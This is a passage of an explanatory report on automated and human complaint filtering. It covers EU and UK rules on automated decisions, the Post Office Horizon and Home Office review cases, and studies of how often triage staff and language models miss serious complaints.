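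The agency could reply that the SCHUFA case involved three parties, and that the court wanted to close a gap between two organisations. An agency that both labels and decides complaints holds all the information itself, so there is less of a gap. It could also argue that the stopped payment harmed the tenant, while the label only left her situation unchanged. This second reply is weaker, because if a review would have restored her payment, losing the review costs her that money.

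A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the EU court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the score. The tenant would also need similar evidence of how staff treat low-priority complaints, and she may not know that hers has a label.

She may do better with the simpler argument that she already has a right to human intervention, if the original decision was automated and had a significant effect on her. An agency that lets a filter close her request, or leaves it unread, has denied her that right whether or not the label was a second decision. Article 12(3) of the GDPR also gives an organisation one month to tell people what it has done about a request under Articles 15 to 22, and up to two months more if requests are complex or numerous. An organisation that owes someone human intervention under Article 22 can deal with other people first, but it can't postpone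 the request indefinitely.

### Attempts to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included a new version of Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the new version would have allowed automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with limited exceptions. A company could have called an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The EU's data protection authorities objected. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a law firm's summary, reports that they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, which the SCHUFA ruling had confirmed.

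The change soon lost support among member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to have been dropped from their first compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June 2026, lists more than a dozen remaining changes to the GDPR, none of them to Article 22. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft published the same month largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

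Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that final negotiations can start only once Parliament has settled its own position. For now, Article 22 reads as it did when the court decided the SCHUFA case.

A less prominent amendment could matter more for complaint filters. The GDPR already lets an organisation refuse a request that it can show is manifestly unfounded or excessive. According to the June note from the Council of the EU, some governments wanted organisations to need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. The presidency warned that this would affect people's rights and could increase disputes, but left the wording in brackets for discussion. A lower burden of proof would make it easier to defend software that automatically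 rejected long or repeated requests.

### Newer rights to reach a person

The EU has gone further for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Under its Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a person may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. This right covers decisions that software made or supported, so a platform can't avoid a review by having an employee approve the software's recommendation. The time limit applies even to requests that the platform has labelled low priority.

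Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most of their significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest it.

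Under the Act, a decision is automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test has to consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. This requirement could help a person whose complaint got a low score. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

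Some US states have created rights for particular industries or kinds of decision. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 578, has required food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when an automated system can't resolve their problem. Since 2025, another California law, SB 1120, has required a physician or other qualified health professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses or delays treatment as medically unnecessary.

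In January 2027, California's privacy regulations will add a broader right to opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A business can generally avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. None of these California rules would help someone who had lost a social media account.

### Reviewers who approve everything

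A company could satisfy the wording of Article 22(3) by hiring someone to open each appeal, look at the software's recommendation and click to confirm it. A person would have intervened, but the complainant would be no better off. A reviewer who must finish 600 appeals in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to read a two-page letter, let alone check whether it is true.

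Griffin and Stallman expect this to happen if the law requires a person to review every complaint, because moderators already work to demanding quotas and people tend to defer to software. Experiments and case records could show how often reviewers correct software, but a legal right to a reviewer doesn't guarantee a correction.

A nominal human reviewer can leave people with fewer rights than having no reviewer. If an employee just clicks to confirm an automated ban, the company can argue that the ban was never a solely automated decision, so the user has no right to human intervention under Article 22.

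Regulators and courts have tried to prevent token human review. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, adopted in 2018, require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers' accounts, so Article 22 applied. The SCHUFA ruling supports the same conclusion, because a reviewer who almost always confirms the software's output is drawing strongly on it.

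California's new regulations are more specific. For human involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the regulations don't set a minimum time for each case, so a company could give its reviewers complete files and full authority, then set a quota that left them no time to use either.

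A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most complaints may be unfounded. A careful reviewer would reject 80 percent of the appeals in the earlier example, where 5,000 of the 25,000 came from wrongly banned people. To distinguish careful reviewers from those who just approve the software's recommendations, someone independent would have to decide a sample of the same appeals without seeing those recommendations.

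Supporters of a human guarantee can answer that lawmakers should keep the requirement and define the reviewer's job better. Lawmakers could start with decisions that take away someone's account, income or home. The reviewer would have to read the complaint and the evidence behind the original decision by a fixed date, before anyone closed the case. This guarantee would cover fewer complaints than one that applied to all of them, but it would be much harder to meet by just clicking a button. It would also cost more, and the organisation paying for the reviewers would lose money on many of the decisions they reversed.

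## The case that incentives matter more than the technology

People who hold the third view argue that an organisation saves money by ignoring good complaints unless someone penalises it for doing so. They say clerks can ignore complaints just as software can, and did so for decades before language models existed.

### How clerks ration their time

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people directly and have to use their own judgement. Their employers almost never have enough staff to meet public demand. Hiring more staff doesn't close the gap for long, because a better service attracts more people.

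So the staff ration their services. They make people queue and put everyone through the same routine. They favour cases likely to turn out well, which Lipsky called creaming. They may give out little information, or make a visit so unpleasant that people don't come back. To save time, they also adopt other officials' judgements instead of forming their own. Staff can do all of this without malice. Lipsky argued that these habits together are the policy the public gets, whatever is written in law.

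Suppose a clerk at the benefits agency has sixty complaints on her desk and time for twenty. She takes the ones with tidy payslips attached, because they need ten minutes each. When the tenant phones, the clerk looks at the screen, says the recorded income is over the limit, and moves on to the next call. The tenant gives up, and her complaint has been filtered out without any AI.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides the burdens that such encounters place on the public into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. The tenant has to find out that she can object and then collect the documents, all while afraid of losing her home. Lipsky's clerks impose these burdens to get through the day. Herd and Moynihan argue that politicians and managers often impose them deliberately, because a long form can shrink a programme without a vote, just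 as a burdensome complaint process can reduce the number of complaints.

### From clerks to software designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described in 2002 how computers had changed the work Lipsky wrote about. Their examples were student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official decides each case. In what they called a screen-level bureaucracy, the official fills in fields and the software steers the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides. A camera photographs a speeding car, a computer looks up the number plate, and the owner gets a fine without any official considering the case.

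Someone still exercises discretion in such a system, but they do it in advance and for everyone at once. An analyst who defines "income" as whatever employers reported that calendar month has decided the tenant's case, and every case like it, before any of them arose. Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in this, because a clerk's moods and dislikes no longer affect the decision. They also noted that help desks were almost the only places in these agencies where staff still dealt with the public. A complaint filter automates much of that remaining contact.

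On the third view, which builds on their account, designers work closer to managers than clerks do and write the managers' targets into the software. A clerk who feels sorry for the tenant can choose to miss a target, but nobody can do that when the target is a threshold in a program.

### The Post Office's Horizon helpline

Britain's Post Office ran a complaint channel in which people answered complaints about a faulty computer system. The system, Horizon, was built by Fujitsu and kept the accounts of the Post Office's branches. There are more than 11,000 branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally told the subpostmaster to pay the missing amount. Because of faults in the system, hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongly accused of theft and fraud, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift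 action to deliver full and fair compensation*.

Horizon had no function for disputing a shortfall, so a subpostmaster who thought the figure was wrong had to phone a helpline. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, has said that a £2,000 shortfall doubled when she followed the helpline's instructions. Many others told the public inquiry that helpline staff had assured them nobody else was having problems. About 550 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, joined a lawsuit that reached the High Court (2019). In a court document held by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, they alleged that the Post Office misinformed callers about problems with Horizon.

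Those are callers' accounts and a legal allegation, but the courts and the inquiry have established that Horizon was unreliable and that the Post Office had reason to know it. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that the court found Horizon was "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010. A Post Office board paper summarised another finding, that there was a "material risk" of bugs causing shortfalls in branches. Payne's *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (2025) reports the inquiry's conclusion in July 2025 that the organisation's leaders ought to have realised the system made errors, yet had "maintained the fiction" that its figures could be trusted. Callers who were told that the system was fine were therefore hearing the organisation's official position.

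Writing instead of phoning didn't necessarily work either. Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales who later led the lawsuit, wrote to the people he had been told were handling his dispute, but they didn't acknowledge his letters. The Post Office took 15 months to decide how to resolve the matter, then gave him 16 days to reply, according to a passage from the 2019 judgment in evidence published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). It explained in its letter that it had needed "a consistent approach for all such cases", and the judge inferred that there were others. Somebody at the Post Office had therefore grouped similar complaints, as a good complaint system should, and the result was a delay.

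The Post Office had strong reasons not to look further into shortfalls. Subpostmasters who accepted a shortfall paid it back, and admitting that one was false would have cast doubt on the others, and on the prosecutions. Having people answer the phone didn't protect subpostmasters from these incentives. A call handler who can't examine the software or cancel a debt isn't offering human review, as supporters of a human guarantee could point out. But an organisation decides how much power its call handlers have, and it can give them very little.

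Horizon is weaker evidence that incentives matter *more* than technology. The Post Office trusted a computer's figures over a person's word, and English courts generally presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters might have found a colleague's handwritten ledger easier to dispute. The case also doesn't show how the same staff would have treated the same callers if the Post Office had borne the losses itself.

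### When the Home Office took over its own appeals

A change in British immigration law provides a better comparison. Until 2014, many people could appeal to an independent tribunal if the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, refused them permission to stay. The Immigration Act 2014 cut the types of decision that carried a right of appeal from 17 to four. It replaced most of the other appeals with administrative review, in which a different Home Office official checks the decision for caseworking errors. The government expected to save £261 million over ten years.

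*An inspection of the Administrative Review processes* (Bolt, 2016), a report by Britain's independent inspector of borders and immigration, gives success rates from before and after administrative reviews replaced appeals. In 2012/13, applicants won 49 percent of appeals in "managed migration" cases, where people already in Britain ask to stay longer. From April to September 2015, only 8 percent of reviews of decisions made inside the country succeeded (191 of 2,369). The immigration lawyer Colin Yeo, quoted by EIN, cited the lower success rate when he called the new process "a very poor replacement for appeals".

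The fall from 49 to 8 percent exaggerates the change. Tribunals could also allow appeals for reasons other than caseworking errors, and the Home Office estimated that caseworking errors explained about 60 percent of the appeals it lost. Those losses were roughly 29 percent of all appeals, which is the fairer figure to compare with 8 percent. Students also lost their appeal rights in October 2014, months before other migrants, so the early reviews and the old appeals covered different mixes of people.

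Bolt's inspectors avoided much of this problem by checking files themselves. In a sample of 140 in-country reviews, the reviewers had withdrawn seven refusals, all correctly. The inspectors found 11 more that the reviewers should have withdrawn. A perfect reviewer would have overturned 18 of the 140, or 13 percent, which is still far below 29 percent. Much of the fall may therefore come from the mix of cases or the narrower scope of review. But a different mix of cases doesn't excuse the reviewers for catching only seven of the 18 wrong refusals. In seven of the 11 cases they missed, the Home Office backed down after the applicant threatened or started legal action.

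The reviewers worked much as Lipsky would have expected. In 71 of the 133 unsuccessful reviews in the sample, the letter to the applicant did not address every relevant issue, and many letters simply repeated the original refusal. Of 40 applications that the Home Office had rejected as invalid before any review began, 12 were valid.

Other parts of the same department did better. Reviewers overseas found 14 of the 20 wrong refusals in their sample, and reviewers at the border found all eight in theirs. These numbers are small, but they don't fit a simple theory of incentives. Overseas reviewers mostly worked in the same offices as the officials they were checking, while the in-country team had its own premises and managers. But the overseas reviewers were more senior and looked at the whole decision instead of only the points the applicant had raised. Their skill and instructions mattered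 more than the in-country team's formal independence.

Supporters of the third view can answer that the Home Office chose those staff and those instructions. Before the change, it had promised to compare review results with its record at appeal and investigate any discrepancy. Bolt found no evidence that anyone had questioned the 8 percent.

They can also point to what happened when the Home Office wanted applicants to succeed. In November 2018 the team began reviewing decisions under the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens already living in Britain stay after Brexit. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews*, found that the department was determined to give these applicants every assistance. Reviewers could consider new evidence and ask for more, and they overturned a significantly higher share of decisions. In most other cases they could look only at what the first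 official had seen. Bolt concluded that the process in those cases was aimed more at showing that the Home Office had made no error than at getting the applicant the best outcome. It was of little or no value to people refused because an official hadn't believed them.

This is the strongest evidence in the immigration case for the third view, because the same unit treated two groups differently after its employer set different aims. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the aims, because new evidence would have raised the success rate even if the reviewers were indifferent, and the two groups were appealing against different kinds of decision.

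The official success rate for in-country reviews later rose from 16 percent for the whole of 2015–16 to 31 percent in 2018–19, apparently returning to the tribunal's record on caseworking errors, though Bolt considered the Home Office's data unreliable. Some of the corrections went to people who had been given permission to stay, but for the wrong length or with the wrong conditions. Staff said a new computer system "isn't very good at calculating leave". Fixing those mistakes was useful, but counting them makes the success rate a poor measure of how many wrongly refused people got their refusals overturned.

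By 2025 the main problem with administrative reviews was delay. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that inspectors read 114 decision notices and had concerns about the reasoning in only one. But in June 2025 the average in-country review took 185 days, when the original promise was 28, and 28,193 cases were waiting. Staff used basic keyword searches to find people at risk and had no written policy on whom to prioritise. Some students whose case contained a clear error preferred to submit a new visa application, because a review would have finished after their course began.

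Part of the backlog was bad luck, because in 2021 the unit received about 13,000 applications under an old agreement with Turkey when it had forecast 164. The way reviews were funded made the backlog harder to clear. According to the Home Office's *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026), each review costs £246 and brings in about £20 in fees, after refunds and waivers. The department estimates that the courts and the justice ministry saved £217 million over ten years, while it ran a £35 million shortfall itself. The review unit repeatedly asked for more permanent staff, but other priorities came first. To speed up reviews, an official would have had to spend the Home Office's money on a service whose savings went to other bodies.

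However, an organisation that escapes outside review doesn't always take advantage of it, at least in its initial decisions. When the government removed the full right of appeal from people refused visas to visit their families, refusals didn't rise and decisions didn't get worse overall, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *Inspection of family visitor visa applications*. The department had trained its staff and improved its processes.

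### Whether AI changes the problem in kind

The best reply to the third view is that this history is accurate but isn't a guide to what comes next, because a program can treat complainants in ways that an office of clerks can't.

An AI filter applies one rule to everyone. Suppose each clerk wrongly dismisses one in ten well-founded complaints, and the clerks' mistakes are unrelated. A person who takes a well-founded complaint to three clerks has a one in a thousand chance of being dismissed by all three. A program with the same error rate will generally repeat its mistake each time she resubmits the complaint. But clerks' mistakes are seldom so independent. Subpostmasters who phoned the Horizon helpline repeatedly, for example, could hear the same official line each time. A faulty program is also easier to correct, because one change fixes it for everybody.

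A program also doesn't make quiet exceptions. Lipsky's clerks sometimes bent a rule for someone they felt sorry for, which softened bad policies but also favoured people the clerks found sympathetic. Removing discretion removes both effects, and whether complainants lose overall depends on how harsh the rule is.

The argument about cost is more serious. The Home Office expects an in-country reviewer to decide 1.8 cases a day, so refusing people takes time and wages, as helping them does. Software could reject all 28,193 waiting cases overnight for very little money. The long queue is a bad service, but the people in it can still win. A department that only wanted to clear the queue would be more tempted to refuse them if refusals were cheap.

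Supporters of the third view can accept this point. The same software could search the 28,193 files overnight for officials' mistakes, and the department's incentives would determine which task it was used for. Staff time used to limit how much refusing and careful checking an organisation could do. If AI removes that limit, it does change the problem, because incentives then matter more than they did before.

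The last difference is that a complaint filter leaves nobody on the front line to notice a pattern or tell outsiders about it. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon, spoke to the BBC in 2015 and later gave evidence for the subpostmasters in court. But the Post Office had staff who could see the pattern for years, and this did little to help subpostmasters until the matter reached court. Front-line staff are a safeguard mainly when someone outside the organisation can hear from them and act.

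### What logs can add

Software has an advantage over human reviewers because it can keep a full log. An organisation can store each complaint, its score and the version of the program that scored it. An auditor can then run old complaints through the program again, or change one detail to see whether the result changes. An auditor can't rerun a clerk's phone call in this way, and human reviewers often leave poor records. In 18 of the 40 border reviews that Bolt's inspectors sampled in 2015, the reviewer hadn't recorded any consideration of the applicant's points in either of the places where it belonged.

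Horizon shows the limits of this argument, since it was a computer system with plenty of records. According to Henderson Chambers, the Post Office argued in court that its own internal documents were wrong where they recognised shortcomings in Horizon. The board paper notes that Fujitsu could edit branch data remotely, with "inadequate" controls. The records helped the subpostmasters only after hundreds of them had sued and a judge examined the evidence. An organisation with a reason to hide its mistakes also has a reason to keep logs short, private or easy to alter. Logs are most useful when a regulator decides what they contain and can read them without asking permission.

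### An experiment that could settle it

The dispute is partly factual, and a fair test would compare people and software under the same incentives. An insurer could send a random half of its complaints to clerks and the other half to a program, with the same targets and the same rules for closing complaints. Independent reviewers would then judge a sample from each half, including closed complaints, without knowing whether a clerk or the program had sorted them. The main measure would be the share of well-founded complaints that reached someone able to change the decision.

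The insurer would then repeat the test after a regulator changed the incentive, for instance by charging a penalty for every well-founded complaint closed unread. If incentives matter most, clerks and software should perform about equally in each round, and both should improve after the penalty. If the technology matters most, the gap between them should stay roughly the same and the penalty should make little difference. If AI amplifies incentives, the software should improve more than the clerks. It might let through 40 percent of well-founded complaints before the penalty and 85 percent after it, while the clerks go from 60 to 75.

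Neither British case can replace this test, because the Home Office changed the reviewers, the rules and the mix of cases together, and Horizon had no comparison group. An organisation that is replacing staff with software in stages has both for a while and can compare them. Meta could run the first round now by sending a random sample of account appeals to its remaining human reviewers and to its new models, and letting outsiders check both sets of decisions.

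## How often sorting misses serious complaints

No organisation appears to have run that experiment, so there is no direct measure of how many well-founded complaints a filter loses. The closest evidence comes from medical phone lines, where researchers have long checked how often staff miss urgent callers, and from a few tests of software on written messages.

### Sensitivity and precision

A filter's sensitivity is the share of serious complaints that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged complaints that are serious. An agency can measure precision by reading the complaints its filter flagged. To measure sensitivity, it also has to know how many serious complaints the filter closed.

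Suppose an agency receives 10,000 complaints, 200 of them serious, and its filter correctly classifies 90 percent of the serious ones and 90 percent of the rest. It flags 180 serious complaints and 980 of the 9,800 others, so about 16 percent of the flagged complaints are serious. It closes the remaining 8,840, including 20 serious ones. A manager could truthfully report that 99.8 percent of closures were correct, even though the filter closed one in ten of the serious complaints.

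Now suppose the filter catches only 46 percent of serious complaints, which is how often staff dealt safely with urgent test calls in the medical research described below. It still sorts 90 percent of the others correctly.

| | 90% sensitivity | 46% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Serious complaints flagged | 180 | 92 |
| Other complaints flagged | 980 | 980 |
| Precision | 16% | 9% |
| Complaints closed | 8,840 | 8,928 |
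| Serious complaints closed | 20 | 108 |
| Closures that were correct | 99.8% | 98.8% |

The agency now loses more than half of its serious complaints, but they are so rare that the manager's figure falls by only one percentage point.

### Telephone triage

In telephone triage, a nurse, doctor or trained operator questions a caller and decides how soon the person needs care. Huibers and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, reviewed 34 studies of calls made outside normal surgery hours. They counted a call as unsafe if staff underestimated its urgency or failed to refer someone who needed care. Staff handled 97 percent of calls safely in ten studies of ordinary patients, and 89 percent in five studies of patients with highly urgent problems. In ten more studies, people phoned with invented symptoms that needed urgent attention, and staff handled only 46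 percent of those calls safely. Results in those ten studies ranged from 9 to 100 percent.

The 97 and 46 percent figures can both be true. If one caller in 18 has a highly urgent problem, staff could mishandle 54 percent of those calls and still handle 97 percent of all calls safely. Most callers aren't in danger, so the 97 percent figure mainly reflects how staff treat people who would probably have been fine anyway.

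For urgent calls, it is harder to choose between the 89 percent from real calls and the 46 percent from test calls. Experts who review real calls may be influenced by knowing how the patient fared, whereas researchers who invent a test case decide the right answer in advance. Huibers and colleagues lean towards the studies of real patients, while accepting that test calls can be more objective than medical records. Test cases are few and sometimes unusually difficult, so the 46 percent is best read as a warning about hard cases.

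More recent figures from England show the same gap between the average and the urgent cases. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked 98,946 calls to hospital records. Hospitals admitted about 1,500 callers within a day, although clinicians, usually nurses, had decided that they could wait more than six hours. That is 1.5 percent of all calls, but nearly 19 percent of admitted callers. Some of these 1,500 callers may have become worse after the call.

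Two Dutch studies used callers who pretended to be patients. In Giesen, Ferwerda and colleagues' *Safety of telephone triage in general practitioner cooperatives* (2007), five such callers contacted nurses at four organisations 352 times. The nurses underestimated the urgency of 19 percent of these contacts. They recognised 76 percent of the urgent calls, and when they rated a call as urgent, they were right 83 percent of the time.

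That precision is far higher than the 16 percent in the invented example, partly because urgent calls were common in the test. The published figures imply that they made up about a quarter of the calls. If only 2 percent had been urgent, about 24 percent of the calls that equally skilled nurses marked urgent would have been urgent. An agency therefore can't assume that a filter will be as precise on the complaints it receives as it was in a test, because serious cases may be much rarer among them.

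In the second Dutch study, *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) had callers present seven cases to 17 centres in a total of 357 calls. Staff underestimated urgency in 41 percent of calls and overestimated it in 1 percent.

Six of the cases formed three pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed in a single fact. In one pair, both callers had a nosebleed, but one had also noticed several bruises in the past few hours, a possible sign of a dangerous bleeding disorder. Staff gave the right advice in 96 percent of calls about the ordinary nosebleed and 2 percent of calls about the nosebleed with bruises. The results were the same for a pair about a vomiting child, who in one case had hit his head that afternoon.

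The callers revealed the crucial fact only if staff asked about it, and staff asked an average of 21 percent of the questions that a panel of doctors considered obligatory. Staff mostly gave advice for an ordinary nosebleed, which is correct for most people who phone about one. The patient needed to come in that evening in 153 of the calls, and staff invited the patient to do so in 17 of those.

Asking the right question didn't always lead to the right advice. In six calls, a doctor phoned back a caller with a fever who had mentioned a malaria drug. The doctors should have asked all six to come in, but they told four to look after themselves at home. None of the cases in this study needed immediate care, and the researchers note that staff are known to recognise the most urgent cases very accurately.

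### Urgent patients and well-founded complaints

Sorting complaints is like medical triage in that a few serious cases arrive among many routine ones, from worried people who may not know which details matter. The tenant whose payment stopped might not mention the dates of her wages, just as a parent might not mention a child's fall. In both settings, missing a serious case also does far more harm than checking a routine one. The comparison works best for signs of urgency, such as an eviction date or a threat of self-harm.

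Sorting works less well for merit than for urgency. A patient can usually describe the symptoms that make a call urgent, but whether a complaint is well-founded may depend on a contract, a rule or a payroll file that the complainant has never seen. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) tests how well software predicts whether an independent reviewer will overturn a US health insurer's refusal to pay. The correct prediction for the same description can differ between states because their rules differ, and a description like "My hospital stay was denied" is too vague to predict the outcome. The test therefore lets the software answer that the description is insufficient, which a complaint filter could do too.

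A short description is sometimes enough to sort a complaint. When Californians with state-regulated commercial health plans appealed refusals to cover Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, independent reviewers overturned more than 80 percent of those refusals. A filter could reasonably send every complaint about that drug to a person without knowing anything else about the patient.

Medical mistakes are also easier to discover. A patient who gets worse may phone again or go to hospital, and researchers can find the admission in the records. Huibers and colleagues note that patients who feel unsafe often seek help again in time. A wrongly closed complaint, like a wrongful ban, may leave no such record. Nurses on phone lines also don't usually judge complaints against their own employers.

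These studies are therefore better evidence about sorting by urgency than about sorting by merit. They also mostly measure people, some guided by software, so they don't give an error rate for AI. But they show that experienced people miss many serious cases too.

### The Universal Credit journal

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to look for urgent messages from people who receive Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Claimants write to their case managers through an online journal, which carries about two million messages a month. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, the tool looks for particular words and phrases, gives each a weight, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability passes a threshold, the tool highlights the message in red for the case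 manager.

In 2024 the tool's recall (or sensitivity), the share of urgent messages it flags, was 79.7 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are urgent, was 15.3 percent. If 1 percent of messages were urgent, roughly the share in the data DWP used to build the tool, it would flag about 16,000 urgent messages a month, miss about 4,000 and raise about 88,000 false alarms.

The true sensitivity may be lower. DWP built and tested the tool using messages that specialist staff had flagged by hand, but the staff had flagged only messages containing particular keywords. An urgent message without those words could count as non-urgent in the data, so a tool that ignored it would appear correct. The record also lists unusual spelling as a risk.

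A missed flag does limited damage, because case managers read the other messages too. Staff guidance in DWP's *Journal messaging* tells them to raise the alarm themselves if the tool hasn't flagged a worrying message. The tool replaced a manual process that took more than 24 hours, so it can speed up help for many people even if it misses one urgent message in five. If an agency used the same tool to decide which messages staff read, it would leave about 4,000 urgent messages unread each month at the same assumed rate.

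DWP also scans about 25,000 letters a day for signs that the writer is vulnerable. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes testing this tool on at least 15 invented documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. After launch, staff reviewed its output daily and adjusted its thresholds. The record gives no figures for precision or sensitivity. Reading the letters the tool flagged would have revealed false alarms, but not the letters it had missed.

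### Tests of language models

Both DWP tools use older technology than current chatbots, and newer language models might do better. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians read each message and judged that 165 described a hazard. The researchers told the models to put safety first and to pass a message on if in doubt.

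Claude Opus 4.7 caught 30 percent of the real hazardous messages, GPT-5.5 caught 32 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2 percent. On 41 messages that physicians wrote for testing, the same models caught 82, 85 and 30 percent respectively. The real messages used simpler language and far more colloquialisms. When the researchers also gave the models labelled examples, Claude and GPT-5.5 caught every hazard in the physicians' messages but fewer than before in the real ones.

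Gemini detected only three of the 165 hazards but classified 91 percent of all messages correctly, compared with 82 percent for both Claude and GPT-5.5. A manager who chose a filter by overall accuracy would therefore have picked Gemini. Newer models may do much better, but a buyer should ask what share of hazards they detect in real messages. The models in this test received one message at a time and couldn't ask the patient questions.

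Koh (2025), in *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, found a similar problem when older models classified 1,816 complaints to clinics in Singapore. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 79 percent accurate at identifying highly severe complaints. But only 21 percent of complaints were highly severe, so a program that never used the label would have been equally accurate. The model's F1 score, which is close to 1 only if precision and sensitivity are both high, was 0.29. For complaints about moderate harm, its accuracy was 95.5 percent and its F1 score was 0.15. Koh did not score the category for major harm because it contained only one complaint.

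In *AI Appeals Processor*, Beskorovainyi (2026) compared how accurately models and government clerks sorted Russian-language letters from the public by type, using experts' labels as the right answers. The best model chose the right one of three types for 82 percent of letters, compared with 67 percent for individual clerks. An agency that rejects software because of its errors may therefore be keeping a process that makes more of them. But deciding whether a letter is a complaint or an application is a different task from finding the few urgent letters in a large pile. The agency in the study also had a clerk check every label, and it used a slightly less accurate model because retraining it took fewer resources.

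The British bank NatWest has tested a chatbot that can ask questions, which the staff in the Dutch test calls often failed to do. *Helping Customers in Distress*, a paper by the bank's researchers (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), describes how the chatbot talks to customers about suspicious payments and sends each case to the fraud, scams or disputes team. In about 3,000 simulated conversations, it classified cases up to 30.6 percent more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's experts played the customers, the gain was 16 percent. The chatbot also had to recognise when to hand a customer over to another channel, for example because the customer seemed vulnerable, and its precision and recall on this task were both above 90 percent.

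This is the most encouraging of these tests, but most of it used software to simulate customers from transcripts of real calls. Basu and colleagues found that scripted messages can make a model look much better than real messages do. The bank also reports its gains over the phone menu but not how accurate the menu was. The bank designed the chatbot to send customers to specialist teams, so even a customer it misdirects still reaches someone.

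### Which complaints are hardest to sort

A complaint with an unusual fact is hard to sort because most of it looks routine. The tenant's message about her wages resembles thousands of messages from people whose income did rise. A program that learns from past outcomes will tend to treat her message like the others, as the Dutch staff did with the nosebleeds.

Poor writing is a problem mainly when it leaves facts out. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used software to rewrite complaints about US financial companies, each in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, social class and home area. Three AI systems then decided whether the person should get money, some other remedy or nothing. On average, groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they got money. Priest also used software to make stronger and weaker versions of some complaints.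 The stronger versions added a documented bank error and a financial loss, while the weaker ones attributed the problem to the customer's own mistake or to agreed terms. The difference in results between the strong and weak versions was at least 49 times the largest gap between groups.

But wording still mattered in individual cases. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. Those rates are more worrying than they look, because few complaints got money. GPT-4o mini, one of the three systems, awarded money in 8.6 percent of its decisions and decided differently on two versions of the same complaint 3.8 percent of the time. So when it awarded money for one version, it denied money for another version about 22 percent of the time. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but the disagreement persisted when Priest excluded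 those a checker had caught.

Real people who struggle to write may also leave out a date, a name or the point of the complaint, all of which Priest's rewriting software was told to keep. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI in environmental law enforcement, describes citizens' complaints as usually colloquial, emotional and incomplete. In one test, a model must judge whether a complaint is specific enough for officials to check, and identify what is missing. An agency could use that list to ask the writer for more information, or it could close the complaint as too vague, even though someone who writes only that the river smells bad may be the first to report a chemical leak.

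Letters that raise several issues are hard to sort because many programs have to choose one label. Beskorovainyi found that most of the remaining errors arose because the legal definitions of a complaint and an application overlap and many letters contain both. Koh's models also had to choose one main issue per complaint, and they processed only the first 3,000 characters, which cut 2.6 percent of the complaints short. This limit would have mattered much more with the 150-page letters that South Africa's ombud now receives.

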